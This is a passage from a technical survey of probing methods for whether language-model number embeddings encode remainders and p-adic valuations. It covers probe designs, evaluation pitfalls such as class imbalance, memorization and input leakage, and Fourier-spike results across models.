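Sun and colleagues instead train a circular probe by penalizing the difference between the predicted digit and the correct one. This penalty can be far too large where the circle wraps from 9 back to 0. If the correct digit is 0 and the angle corresponds to 9.9, the point is only 0.1 steps away on the circle, but the penalty treats the error as 9.9 steps. Fitting to the anchor points avoids this. Sun and colleagues also tried predicting the digit by linear regression and rounding, which did poorly at every layer, while logistic regression and the circular probe did well in the later ones. A failed regression on digit values is therefore weak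 evidence that a linear classifier would fail.

A circular probe can also work on a reduced version of the activations. To look for circles of weekdays and months, Feucht and colleagues first kept only the five directions in which the activations vary most. This leaves few weights to fit, but the probe misses any circle outside those directions.

Levy and Geva fit one circular probe per digit and join the predicted digits to recover the full number, in bases 2 to 14, 1000 and 2000. The predicted digits also give remainders modulo powers of the base and, when the base is prime, the valuation at that prime. Accuracy on the full number is hard to compare between bases because one wrong digit makes the prediction wrong, and a number near 2000 has eleven digits in binary but only four in decimal.

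A circular probe for the tens digit and a Fourier probe of period 100 have different targets, though both targets repeat every 100 integers. The digit probe's target is 7/10 of a turn for every number from 70 to 79. The Fourier probe's target advances by 1/100 of a turn with each integer, so it is 72/100 of a turn for 72.

A probe can also be built from class averages. Let μ_r be the average activation of the integers with remainder r modulo T, and μ the average over all the integers. The differences μ_r − μ span a subspace of at most T − 1 dimensions, because they sum to zero when the classes are the same size. The probe projects each activation onto this subspace and assigns it to the nearest class average. Fu and colleagues show that the class averages contain exactly the embeddings' Fourier components at period T and its harmonics. For T = 10, the subspace can have nine dimensions, one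 from period 2 and two each from periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 5/2.

Class averages can be far apart while the classes still overlap. Fisher's discriminant, a classical method that Fu and colleagues use for analysis, takes this into account by finding the direction v that maximizes

(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v).

Here S_B measures the spread of the class averages, and S_W measures the spread within the classes. With a thousand integers and 1,024 coordinates, S_W has no inverse, so the activations must first be reduced to fewer dimensions.

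**Nonlinear probes for comparison.** An MLP probe inserts a hidden layer before computing the scores:

s(x) = W_2 max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

Sun and colleagues use a probe with 512 hidden units. Fu and colleagues add a kernel method, which classifies an activation by its similarity to the training examples and learns which directions matter for that similarity. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) compares a standard MLP probe with one that has only ten hidden units and with a single softmax layer. If only the larger probes succeed, the information may be present in nonlinear form, or the probe may be doing the arithmetic itself. For instance, an MLP given decimal digits can combine the tens and units digits to test for divisibility by 4, which a linear probe can't do.

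The table gives the size of each probe for n mod 10, with 1,024 coordinates and offsets included.

| Probe | Numbers to fit or estimate |
|---|---|
| Binary logistic regression (divisibility by 10 only) | 1,025 |
| Circular probe | 2,050 |
| Ten class averages | 10,240 |
| Softmax regression | 10,250 |
| MLP with 512 hidden units | 529,930 |

**Recovering n first.** Štefánik and colleagues' probe recovers the number itself. It scores each candidate value r from 0 to 999 by

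s_r(x) = Σ_j A_j sin(ω_j r + φ_j) (w_j · x),

and learns the amplitudes A_j, frequencies ω_j, phases φ_j and weights w_j. Ordinary softmax regression with a thousand classes could not predict an integer that was missing from its training set, because it would have no examples for that class. Here the sine waves determine the scores for unseen integers as well. Once the probe has found n, ordinary code can compute any remainder or valuation, but this code does the division that a direct probe would have to read from the activations. Success shows that n is recoverable, and a direct linear probe for n mod 7 could still fail.

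### Probes for valuations

Valuations have no upper limit, so the simplest label is the capped valuation min(v_p(n), K), which also puts 0 in the top class. There are three main ways to predict it:

| Design | Formula |
|---|---|
| Capped classes | The class k from 0 to K with the highest score w_k · x + b_k |
| Ladder of binary probes | Σ_{k=1}^{K} 1[w_k · x + b_k > 0] |
| Direct regression | w · x + b, rounded to a whole number |

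Probe k of the ladder tests whether p^k divides n. Direct regression can also use uncapped valuations if the data exclude 0. When probing for the size of a number, Zhu and colleagues predicted log₂(n) rather than n for numerical stability. The valuation v_2(n) doesn't need a logarithm because it is never larger than log₂(n).

The three designs differ in how much they require of the activations. If rounded regression is always right, a perfect ladder also exists, because every probe can use the regression's weights, with cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. If the ladder is perfect, some classifier with capped classes is perfect too. This classifier gives class 0 the score 0 and class k the sum of the first k ladder scores. The sum rises with k as long as p^k divides n and falls afterwards, so the correct class has the highest score.

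The reverse implications don't hold. The score u = 4d_0 + 2d_1 + d_2 from the previous section separates the capped valuations with cut-offs at unequal distances, so a ladder works on binary digits where regression fails. A ladder can also fail when the classes are in the wrong order. If one coordinate is −1 for valuation 1, 0 for valuation 0 and 1 for valuation 2 or more, the three classes are easy to separate, but no single cut-off separates even numbers from odd ones. Capped classes are therefore the most permissive test, but the ladder is more informative because it shows which power of p the probe fails at.

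One probe in the ladder may, for example, classify n as divisible by 4 while another classifies it as odd. Adding up the positive results hides such contradictions, so their number is worth reporting. Another rule is to go up the ladder and stop at the first negative result.

Because the count stops at the first "no", probe k can also be trained only on multiples of p^(k−1). For p = 2, this gives each probe about as many positive examples as negative ones, but the number of examples halves at each step. A wrong "no" from an early probe also ends the count too soon.

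**One-bit targets.** Gomezjurado's probes for powers of 2 have a related target,

a_k(n) = ⌊n / 2^(k−1)⌋ mod 2,

which is the k-th binary digit from the right. For 72, or 1001000 in binary, the first four targets are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Gomezjurado presents these probes as measuring what the activations reveal about n mod 2^k beyond n mod 2^(k−1). Over a long range of integers, the k-th digit is almost independent of the lower ones, so a probe can't predict it from the lower digits alone.

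A probe for a single binary digit does not test divisibility or valuation. For example, the fourth digit from the right in 7 (0111 in binary) is 0, but 16 does not divide 7 because the three digits to the right of that 0 are all 1.

A single bit is also easier to read from a circle than divisibility is. On the circle of period 16, the fourth bit is 0 for half of the points and 1 for the other half, and the best straight line leaves a gap of 0.39 between the halves. The multiples of 16 all fall on one point, and the gap between that point and the rest is only 0.08. Probes can therefore score well on the fourth bit but poorly on divisibility by 16.

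### A worked example: v_2 with a cap of 4

Labeling each integer n from 0 to 999 with min(v_2(n), 4) gives 500 integers with label 0, 250 with label 1, 125 with label 2, 62 with label 3, and 63 with label 4. The integers with label 4 are the multiples of 16, including 0.

The ladder needs four yes-or-no labels for each integer:

| Binary probe | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does 2 divide n? | 500 | 500 |
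| Does 4 divide n? | 250 | 750 |
| Does 8 divide n? | 125 | 875 |
| Does 16 divide n? | 63 | 937 |

The next step is to set aside a fifth of the integers from each class for testing. With rounding, the training set has 400, 200, 100, 50 and 50 integers in the five classes, and the test set has 100, 50, 25, 12 and 13. All four probes should use the same split. Otherwise an integer could be in the training set for one probe and the test set for another, and the test of the combined valuation would not be fair. All the activations are then standardized with means and standard deviations computed from the 800 training integers, and four logistic regressions are fit with a penalty on the weights.

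To see what the fit produces, suppose each activation consists of just the last four binary digits of n, with d_0 the last. This is an invented activation, chosen so that the answer is easy to check. With a very small penalty, and after conversion back to raw coordinates, the score of probe k is close to a positive multiple of

s_k = 1/2 − (d_0 + d_1 + … + d_(k−1)).

It is positive only if the last k digits are all 0. The table applies the four probes to six integers.

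| n | Last four binary digits | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | s_4 | Positive scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1011 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0110 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 72 | 1000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 96 | 0000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

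With real activations, the weights would be spread over many coordinates and some predictions would be wrong, but the steps would be the same. If the activations contained no information about n, regression and classification would still score differently. The average label is 0.938, so regression would predict a value near 1 for every integer and be right for a quarter of them. A classifier with capped classes would always predict 0 and be right for half.

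The valuation of 96 is 5, but the cap reduces it to 4. A fifth probe could distinguish 96 from 80, whose valuation is 4. But only 32 of the thousand integers are multiples of 32, which would leave about 26 for training and six for testing.

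## How can a high probe score mislead?

A probe can score well because most integers share one label, because it has memorized the integers, because the input tokens already give the answer, or because it detects a quantity correlated with the intended one. Each problem has its own check, and a probe that passes one can still fail the others.

### Unequal classes

One integer in p^k is a multiple of p^k, and a fraction 1/p of those are also multiples of p^(k+1). The share of integers with valuation exactly k is therefore

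P(v_p(n) = k) = (1 − 1/p) p^(−k).

A probe that always predicts 0 is right 50% of the time for v_2, 67% for v_3 and 80% for v_5. A probe that never predicts that an integer is divisible by 10 is right 90% of the time. Probes for the full remainder avoid this problem because all remainders are equally common.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracies on each class. A probe that never predicts "divisible by 10" gets all the non-multiples right and all the multiples wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

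Cohen's κ instead subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = Σ_c (share of integers in class c) · (share of predictions for class c).

Here p_o is the raw accuracy. For the probe that always predicts "no", p_e = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9, so κ is 0. Fu and colleagues use a simpler formula for remainders modulo T, with p_e = 1/T. This is correct when the classes are equally large, whatever the probe predicts. With unequal classes, it can be far off. For divisibility by 10, setting T = 2 would give the probe that always predicts "no" a κ of 0.8.

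The table gives all three measures for some simple rules, applied to the integers 0 to 999.

| Target | Rule | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 10 | Always no | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| v_2, capped at 4 | Always 0 | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| v_2, capped at 4 | 0 if odd, 1 if even | 75% | 40% | 0.60 |
| v_5, capped at 2 | Always 0 | 80% | 33% | 0 |
| v_5, capped at 2 | 1 if the last digit is 0 or 5, otherwise 0 | 96% | 67% | 0.88 |
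| Divisible by 4 | Yes if the tens digit is even and the last digit is 0, 4 or 8 | 90% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Divisible by 4 | The same, and yes for every last digit of 2 or 6 | 90% | 93% | 0.76 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for valuations because a rule that uses only the last digit reaches 96% accuracy and a κ of 0.88 on v_5 without ever identifying a multiple of 25. Balanced accuracy reflects this failure better, and the accuracy for each value shows it directly, at 100% for valuations 0 and 1 and 0% for valuations of 2 or more.

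The last two rows are both additive digit rules, and they make the same number of errors. The second makes only false positives, which lower balanced accuracy less than false negatives do because non-multiples are three times as common as multiples. Its 93% is the highest balanced accuracy an additive rule can reach on divisibility by 4. A probe trained with equal total weight on each class, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), will tend towards the second rule, so a report should include the training weights along with the score.

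### Memorized integers

In Llama 3.1 8B, each single-token integer has an activation with 4,096 coordinates. Stack the thousand activations as the rows of a matrix X. If the rows are linearly independent, as a thousand vectors in general position are, the equation

X w = y

has a solution w for every list of labels y. A linear probe can therefore fit even the results of a thousand coin tosses without a training error. A circular probe is no safer, because it can send a thousand independent activations to any chosen points on the circle.

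The test integers must therefore be new to the probe. Fu and colleagues divide the thousand integers into ten parts, test on each part in turn with a probe trained on the other nine, and repeat this with three random seeds. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, use twenty parts for probes that recover n itself. In two separate checks, they replace the embeddings with random Gaussian vectors and assign the real embeddings to the wrong integers. Accuracy falls to 0 in both.

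A probe can still memorize arbitrary labels when each integer appears in several prompts, because the extra prompts add examples without adding integers. Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 integers with 20 prompts each, and each activation is a sum e(n) + c(j), with one vector for the integer and one for the prompt. To fit all 20,000 activations, the probe only needs weights with w · e(n) = y_n for each integer and w · c(j) = 0 for each prompt. These are 1,020 conditions on 4,096 weights, so if the vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists for any labels y_n. If the researcher splits the examples at random, the same integers occur in training and testing, and a memorizing probe can reach 100% test accuracy on random labels. The split must therefore put all prompts with the same integer on the same side.

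For addition problems, the test set should hold out values of the integer that determines the label. If the target is a property of the sum, 27 + 45 and 30 + 42 must be on the same side of the train/test split, because both sum to 72.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure memorization. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

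| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP is much better at memorizing, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't consistently raise selectivity.

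Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. Early transformer layers could similarly make it easier to identify individual numbers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of 25 language models, plots selectivity next to accuracy at each layer.

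For number probes, the natural control gives each integer one random label. Hewitt and Liang note that the best possible control accuracy is the share of test examples whose word also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. If the data is split by prompt, so that every test integer also occurs in training, this maximum is 100%. When whole integers are held out, the control can only score at chance, so selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus chance. The control is still worth running because a score above chance would indicate a mistake in the split, but it no longer measures the probe's capacity.

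Many studies shuffle the labels among individual examples instead. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this reduced the average accuracy of a three-class probe to 33.2%. This kind of shuffle gives copies of the same integer different labels, so it can't detect memorized integers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) keeps more of the structure by exchanging whole sequences of labels between inputs. Its parity probes scored at least 99.97% on the real labels and about 50% on the exchanged ones.

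The same difficulty affects the permutation test in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). A quantity counts as decodable if its class averages vary more than they do when the labels are shuffled among problems. By this test, 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity were decodable. But the 10,000 addition problems contain only a hundred values of each operand. If each operand value were given a random label, the class averages would probably pass too, because each class would contain all the problems with certain operand values, and averages over such classes vary more than averages over random problems. The 89% is therefore weak evidence that the activations are organized by each of these quantities.

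**Objections to selectivity.** Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question why a probe should be penalized for memorizing at all. The best way to solve a control task is with a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorizing. They propose using the best available probe to estimate how much information the activations contain about the label, then comparing that with the estimate for a simpler representation of the same input.

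On integers, the measure used by Pimentel and colleagues can't tell trained embeddings from random ones, since distinct vectors of either kind contain all the information about v_2 (2 bits on average over a long range). They accept this consequence and suggest that future work define how easy the information is to extract. Testing linear probes on new integers is one practical way to assess this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so a probe that needs more data or a more complicated rule gets a worse score.

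*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, which makes selectivities from different models or layers hard to compare.

High selectivity also doesn't show what the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. The last-digit rule for v_5 is a counterexample, since it would score 96% on the real labels and beat any control on held-out integers without representing the valuation.

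### What the input already gives away

A high probe score at a later layer may only reflect information that the token embeddings already contained. When each digit has its own token in base 10, the last token determines n mod 10, and with it n mod 2 and n mod 5. In base 8, one of the bases Gomezjurado used for the Collatz encoder, the last token determines n mod 8 and therefore v_2(n) up to a cap of 3. A linear probe can read these values whenever the digit vectors are linearly independent, so random embeddings work as well as trained ones.

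The first baseline is therefore the same type of probe on one-hot digits or on the input embeddings. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, requires a stronger baseline, the best classifier that surface differences allow. That standard is too strict for arithmetic because the digits determine every remainder and valuation, so a powerful enough classifier would get everything right and no probe could beat it.

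Tokens with several digits cause a less obvious leak. In Llama 3.1, 415672 ends in the token 672, which is enough to decide divisibility by 8. If a researcher samples 20,000 six-digit integers and holds out a fifth of them, each of the thousand possible last tokens occurs about 16 times in training, and almost every test integer ends in a token that appeared there. The probe can therefore memorize which last tokens are multiples of 8, even though every test integer is new. To prevent this, the researcher can choose some last tokens and hold out every integer that ends in them. The matching control task gives one random label to each last token rather than to each integer.

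The second baseline is a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. It is needed in addition to the probe on the input digits because random attention and MLP blocks also mix the digits. Some of the resulting features can depend jointly on the tens and units digits, as divisibility by 4 requires. If the probe on the trained network scores higher than the digit probe but no higher than the probe on the untrained network, its advantage over the digit probe may come from the architecture rather than from training.

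An untrained network can be a strong baseline. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from random layers on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, the arithmetic targets were also substantially decodable before training. But the baseline is easy to beat when each integer is a single token, because untrained embeddings are then random vectors, and a probe on them scores at chance on held-out integers.

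A probe that only matches a baseline's accuracy is also not evidence that the model lacks the quantity. The probe on ELMo's second layer had nearly the same accuracy as the one on the untrained network but was much more selective (31.4 against 20.6), which suggests that it relied less on word identity.

### Related quantities

Even a probe that beats these baselines may be reading something other than its target. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with 23 × 17 = 391. The product of the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2, so a probe for the last digit could succeed by reading the product. For this reason, they remove related quantities from the activations before deciding whether a geometric shape belongs to the probed quantity.

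For remainders, one can calculate how far the last digit alone would take a probe. Let g be the greatest common divisor of m and 10. The last digit determines n mod g, which leaves m/g equally likely remainders modulo m. The best guess is right with probability g/m, and

κ = (g − 1) / (m − 1).

Knowing only the last decimal digit of n gives a κ of 0 for n mod m when m = 3, 7 or 9, 0.33 when m = 4 and 0.47 when m = 20. A probe can therefore score well above chance on n mod 4 just by reading parity. Fu and colleagues report a κ of 0.349 for n mod 4 in the embeddings of a 300-million-parameter transformer, and call this nontrivial. Parity alone would give 0.333, so the result is very little evidence that the embeddings distinguish remainder 0 from remainder 2.

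A direct test is to score the probe only on integers that share the same value of the related quantity. For n mod 4, this means testing whether the probe can distinguish remainders 0 and 2 among even integers, where chance is 50%. For valuations, it means scoring the probe for p^k only on multiples of p^(k−1). On v_5, the last-digit rule would then fail at k = 2, because 25 and 35 both end in 5 but only 25 is divisible by 25.

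*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds this idea into the control task. Its probes predict whether the model will succeed from a given state, and could do so using only the state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. The real probes beat the control at all 50 combinations of layer and task examined, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for numbers would shuffle the labels among integers with the same last digit. The control probe for v_5 could then reach about 96%, and only accuracy above that would suggest that the real probe uses more than the last digit.

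Frequency is another possible confounder, because some numbers, such as round ones, appear more often in text. Fu and colleagues tested this by giving a probe only each number's frequency in the training data, and it scored at chance for every modulus they tried. But that probe had to identify the full remainder. A probe might be able to predict divisibility by 10 just by separating common numbers from rare ones, so a probe for divisibility or v_5 needs its own frequency baseline.

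### What to report

A report of a divisibility or valuation probe should state:

- which integer the label describes, the range of integers, the cap on the valuation and the treatment of 0
- the number of test integers in each class
- the base, the tokenizer, and the layer and token position of the activations
- what the split holds out: whole integers, and last tokens too if numbers span several tokens
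- the type of probe, its penalty and class weights, and how the researcher chose them without using the test set
- raw accuracy next to the score of the most common answer, with balanced accuracy or κ
- for valuations, the share correct for each value
- the score with one random label per integer or per last token
- the scores of the same probe on the input digits and on the untrained network
- the score among integers with the same last digit, or among multiples of p^(k−1) for the probe that tests p^k

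## Do language models' number embeddings separate numbers by remainder?

In a model with one token per number, the embedding is the earliest place where a probe could find a remainder. The embeddings start as random vectors with no information about a number's digits, so any pattern in them comes from training. Linear probes recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the embeddings of pretrained language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. They recover remainders modulo 3, 4 and 8 in some of these models, and modulo 7 in only one.

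### Early probes for divisibility

In an early test, *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers* (Ryskina and Knight, 2021) fitted logistic regressions to the embeddings of the integers 1 to 1000 and tested them on 1001 to 2000. Some of the embeddings came from English text and others from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of more than 300,000 sequences such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. The table gives the accuracy of probes that used the whole vector.

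| Embedding | Trained on | Even | Divisible by 3 | Divisible by 4 | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: always the most common answer | – | 50% | 67% | 75% | 87% |
| GloVe | English | 76% | 47% | 71% | 84% |
| Skip-gram | English | 52% | 67% | 75% | 87% |
| FastText | English | 61% | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| LSTM | OEIS | 93% | 71% | 81% | 95% |
| LSA | OEIS | 62% | 67% | 75% | 87% |
| FastText with digit strings | OEIS | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
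| FastText without digit strings | OEIS | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

GloVe, skip-gram and FastText learn vectors from which words occur near each other. LSA compresses a table of which numbers occur in which sequences and ignores the order of the numbers within each sequence. The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, learned to predict the next number in a sequence.

GloVe scores well above the baseline on parity (76% against 50%) and well below it on divisibility by 3 (47% against 67%), so Ryskina and Knight's conclusion that the English embeddings do about as well as the baseline fits skip-gram but not GloVe. Their split also makes the task harder, because the probe is tested on larger numbers than any it was fitted to. A probe that used only the best single coordinate of the LSA vectors got 80% on parity, against 62% for the whole vector, so the extra coordinates lowered accuracy on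 the larger numbers.

The two OEIS FastText rows differ in whether the vectors include digit strings. With digit strings, the vector for 1672 includes a part for the string 672, which also belongs to the training number 672, so a probe can get the answer from shared digits. When digit strings are left out, each number has an independent vector, and the probes still reached 98% to 100%, so patterns of co-occurrence were enough. But OEIS is an unusually helpful source, because some of its sequences list the primes or the multiples of a fixed number, and ordinary text contains few such lists.

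### Fourier spikes

For models trained on ordinary text, the most detailed evidence comes from Fu and colleagues. They start with a discrete Fourier transform over the N = 1000 embeddings e(0) to e(999):

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_{n=0}^{N−1} e(n) e^{−2πiνn}

At frequency ν = 1/10, the factor e^{−2πiνn} makes one full turn every ten integers. Contributions from any part of the embedding that repeats with period 10 add up, while the others largely cancel. A spike at period T is a value of ‖F_{1/T}‖² that is clearly larger than those at neighbouring frequencies.

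Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined. These included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the older GloVe and FastText word vectors. The same spikes appeared when they replaced each integer's embedding with that integer's frequency in the training text.

A spike may reflect only how often people write round numbers. If multiples of 10 are more common than other integers, their frequency has a bump at every tenth integer. By the cosine formula for divisibility, this contains period 10 and all its harmonics in equal measure, including periods 5 and 2, which would be enough to produce the pattern.

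At least one model is an exception to the periodic pattern. Kadlčík and colleagues found little sign of the pattern in the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, although that model got only 0.05% of their addition problems wrong.

### Why a spike is not enough

Theorem 1 of Fu and colleagues connects the spikes to linear probes. Let Φ_T be the total power at period T and its harmonics:

Φ_T = Σ_{ℓ=1}^{T−1} ‖F_{ℓ/T}‖²

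At each of these frequencies, adding T to n adds a whole number of turns, so all integers in a residue class get the same factor. The sum over a thousand embeddings then reduces to a sum over T class averages, which gives two identities:

- spread between the class averages = Φ_T / N
- total spread within the classes = (power at all other nonzero frequencies) / N

A Φ_T of 0 therefore means that the class averages coincide, which rules out a perfect linear probe. A large Φ_T pushes the averages apart, but the classes can still overlap if they are wide enough, as in the one-dimensional example from the second section:

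e(n) = A r + B m, where r = n mod T and m = ⌊n/T⌋.

The variance between classes is A²(T² − 1)/12, which doesn't depend on B. The variance within each class is B²(K² − 1)/12, where K = N/T is the number of integers per class. With T = 10 and A = 5, the between-class variance is 275 times the within-class variance when B = 0.03, but about 0.0003 times it when B = 31.

The example works only if both terms lie on the same axis. Fu and colleagues' project page describes A and B as vectors on independent axes, but a linear probe could then give the B axis a weight of zero and read the remainder from the A axis. A linear probe fails because of variation among numbers with the same remainder along the directions that carry the remainder.

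The spectrum doesn't show which directions those are. Let J be the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction, which is the quantity that Fisher's discriminant maximizes. Let s_max and s_min be the largest and smallest within-class variances along any direction. Fu and colleagues' bounds are equivalent to

Φ_T / (N (T − 1) s_max) ≤ J ≤ Φ_T / (N s_min).

The upper bound is (T − 1) · s_max/s_min times the lower bound. Φ_T is a fair guide to J when the classes spread about equally in every direction, but a very poor one when they are thousands of times wider in some directions than in others.

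### Training different architectures on the same text

To see how often spikes and probes disagree, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models were a Transformer, an LSTM, and two recent recurrent networks with linear updates, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. They used two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights. AdamW is a standard choice, and Muon is newer. The table gives κ in percent for probes of n mod 10.

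| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | near chance |

For parity, κ was 96% for the Transformer and 95% for Gated DeltaNet, while the LSTM was again at chance. The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its J was about a hundred times smaller because its within-class spread was very uneven (s_max/s_min = 8,569). Fu and colleagues note that the LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number frequencies, so its embeddings may contain little information about numbers beyond how often they occur.

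Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four did not change the probe results. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ to 85% for parity and 39% for n mod 10, and lowered s_max/s_min to 1,048. The lack of residual connections therefore explains much of the LSTM's failure. The remaining gap is harder to explain because the LSTM also had fewer parameters than the other models (232 million versus about 320 million), no normalization layers, and dropout.

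Muon helped the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet but not Mamba-2. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, with the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs, so Muon must have affected them indirectly, through the rest of the network.

Two classical methods trained on the same tokens scored in between. For n mod 10, κ was 29.3% for word2vec and 27.1% for PPMI, which is based on how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts.

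### Which patterns in the text matter

Fu and colleagues next kept the Transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed and changed what the model could learn from the text. In some runs they blocked attention between segments of the text to limit how many numbers could influence one another. In others they cut the text into short windows or replaced the numbers.

| Change to the training | κ for n mod 10 |
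|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0% |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.3% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.3% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random according to its frequency | chance |

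The spikes hardly changed in any of these runs, including the last, where only the frequencies of the numbers survived.

Words near a number evidently carry information about its last digit, since κ is 45.0% even when no two numbers share a segment. Relations among the numbers also contribute, since κ is still 28.8% when the numbers are replaced with runs from other documents, which breaks their link to the words. Either source alone gives a κ far below 85.4%. However, the segment experiment probably overstates how much the other numbers contribute, because the segment boundaries also cut each number off from more distant words, and the window experiment shows that shorter context lowers κ by itself.

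Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) help explain how such structure can arise from words alone. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, they prove that when the co-occurrence of words such as calendar months depends only on the interval between them, their embeddings form a circle. The circle persists even after the researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months, which they attribute to an underlying variable that shapes all the co-occurrence statistics. Numbers may behave similarly, but a circle of class averages would not show how widely each class spreads around its average.

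### Models trained only on addition

Models can also learn separable remainders from data other than text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter Transformers from scratch on addition problems, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, or three tokens. In the other, both numbers and their sum were one token each.

With nine-digit numbers, κ was nearly perfect for the moduli 2, 5 and 10 under both optimizers. With single-token numbers, it stayed near chance for every modulus. A circular probe for n mod 10 reached 84% accuracy on the nine-digit models and 11% on the single-token models, compared with 10% for guessing. On the nine-digit models, it did worse than the near-perfect softmax probes, as one would expect, because it has only two coordinates to separate ten classes.

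Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to carrying. When a sum spans several tokens, each output token is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000,

where a_i and b_i are the matching tokens of the two numbers and γ_i is the carry, 0 or 1. For example, 672 + 500 gives the token 172 and a carry of 1. In the single-token problems, sums never exceed 999, so nothing wraps around and the model has no need for remainders.

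The two versions also differ in the amount of training data. Only about 500,000 single-token problems exist, and each was repeated roughly a thousand times in training. With AdamW, one run learned to solve new problems only long after it had fitted the training problems, and another never did. A further experiment therefore used the same six-digit problems with two different tokenizers. Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 became separable when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most six-digit numbers a single token. This supports the explanation, though the second tokenizer needs a far larger vocabulary, so each number token appears much less often in training.

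Carrying modulo 1000 doesn't fully explain why the periods are 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that it pushes the embeddings towards a high Φ_1000, and that a high Φ_1000 implies power at every period that divides 1000. But with a thousand integers, Φ_1000 covers every nonzero frequency, so it is positive unless all the embeddings are identical. All of its power could be at a single frequency unrelated to those periods. Their results in bases 10, 15 and 16 are better evidence about why these periods appear, since they suggest that a network benefits when the base has more than one distinct prime factor.

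### Pretrained models and other moduli

Fu and colleagues ran the same linear probes on eight pretrained models. The table lists their κ in percent, with one row per modulus. The second column is the κ that the last decimal digit alone would give, calculated with the formula (g − 1)/(m − 1) from the previous section.

| Modulus | Last digit alone | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Mamba 2.8B | Falcon-Mamba 7B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) |
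|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
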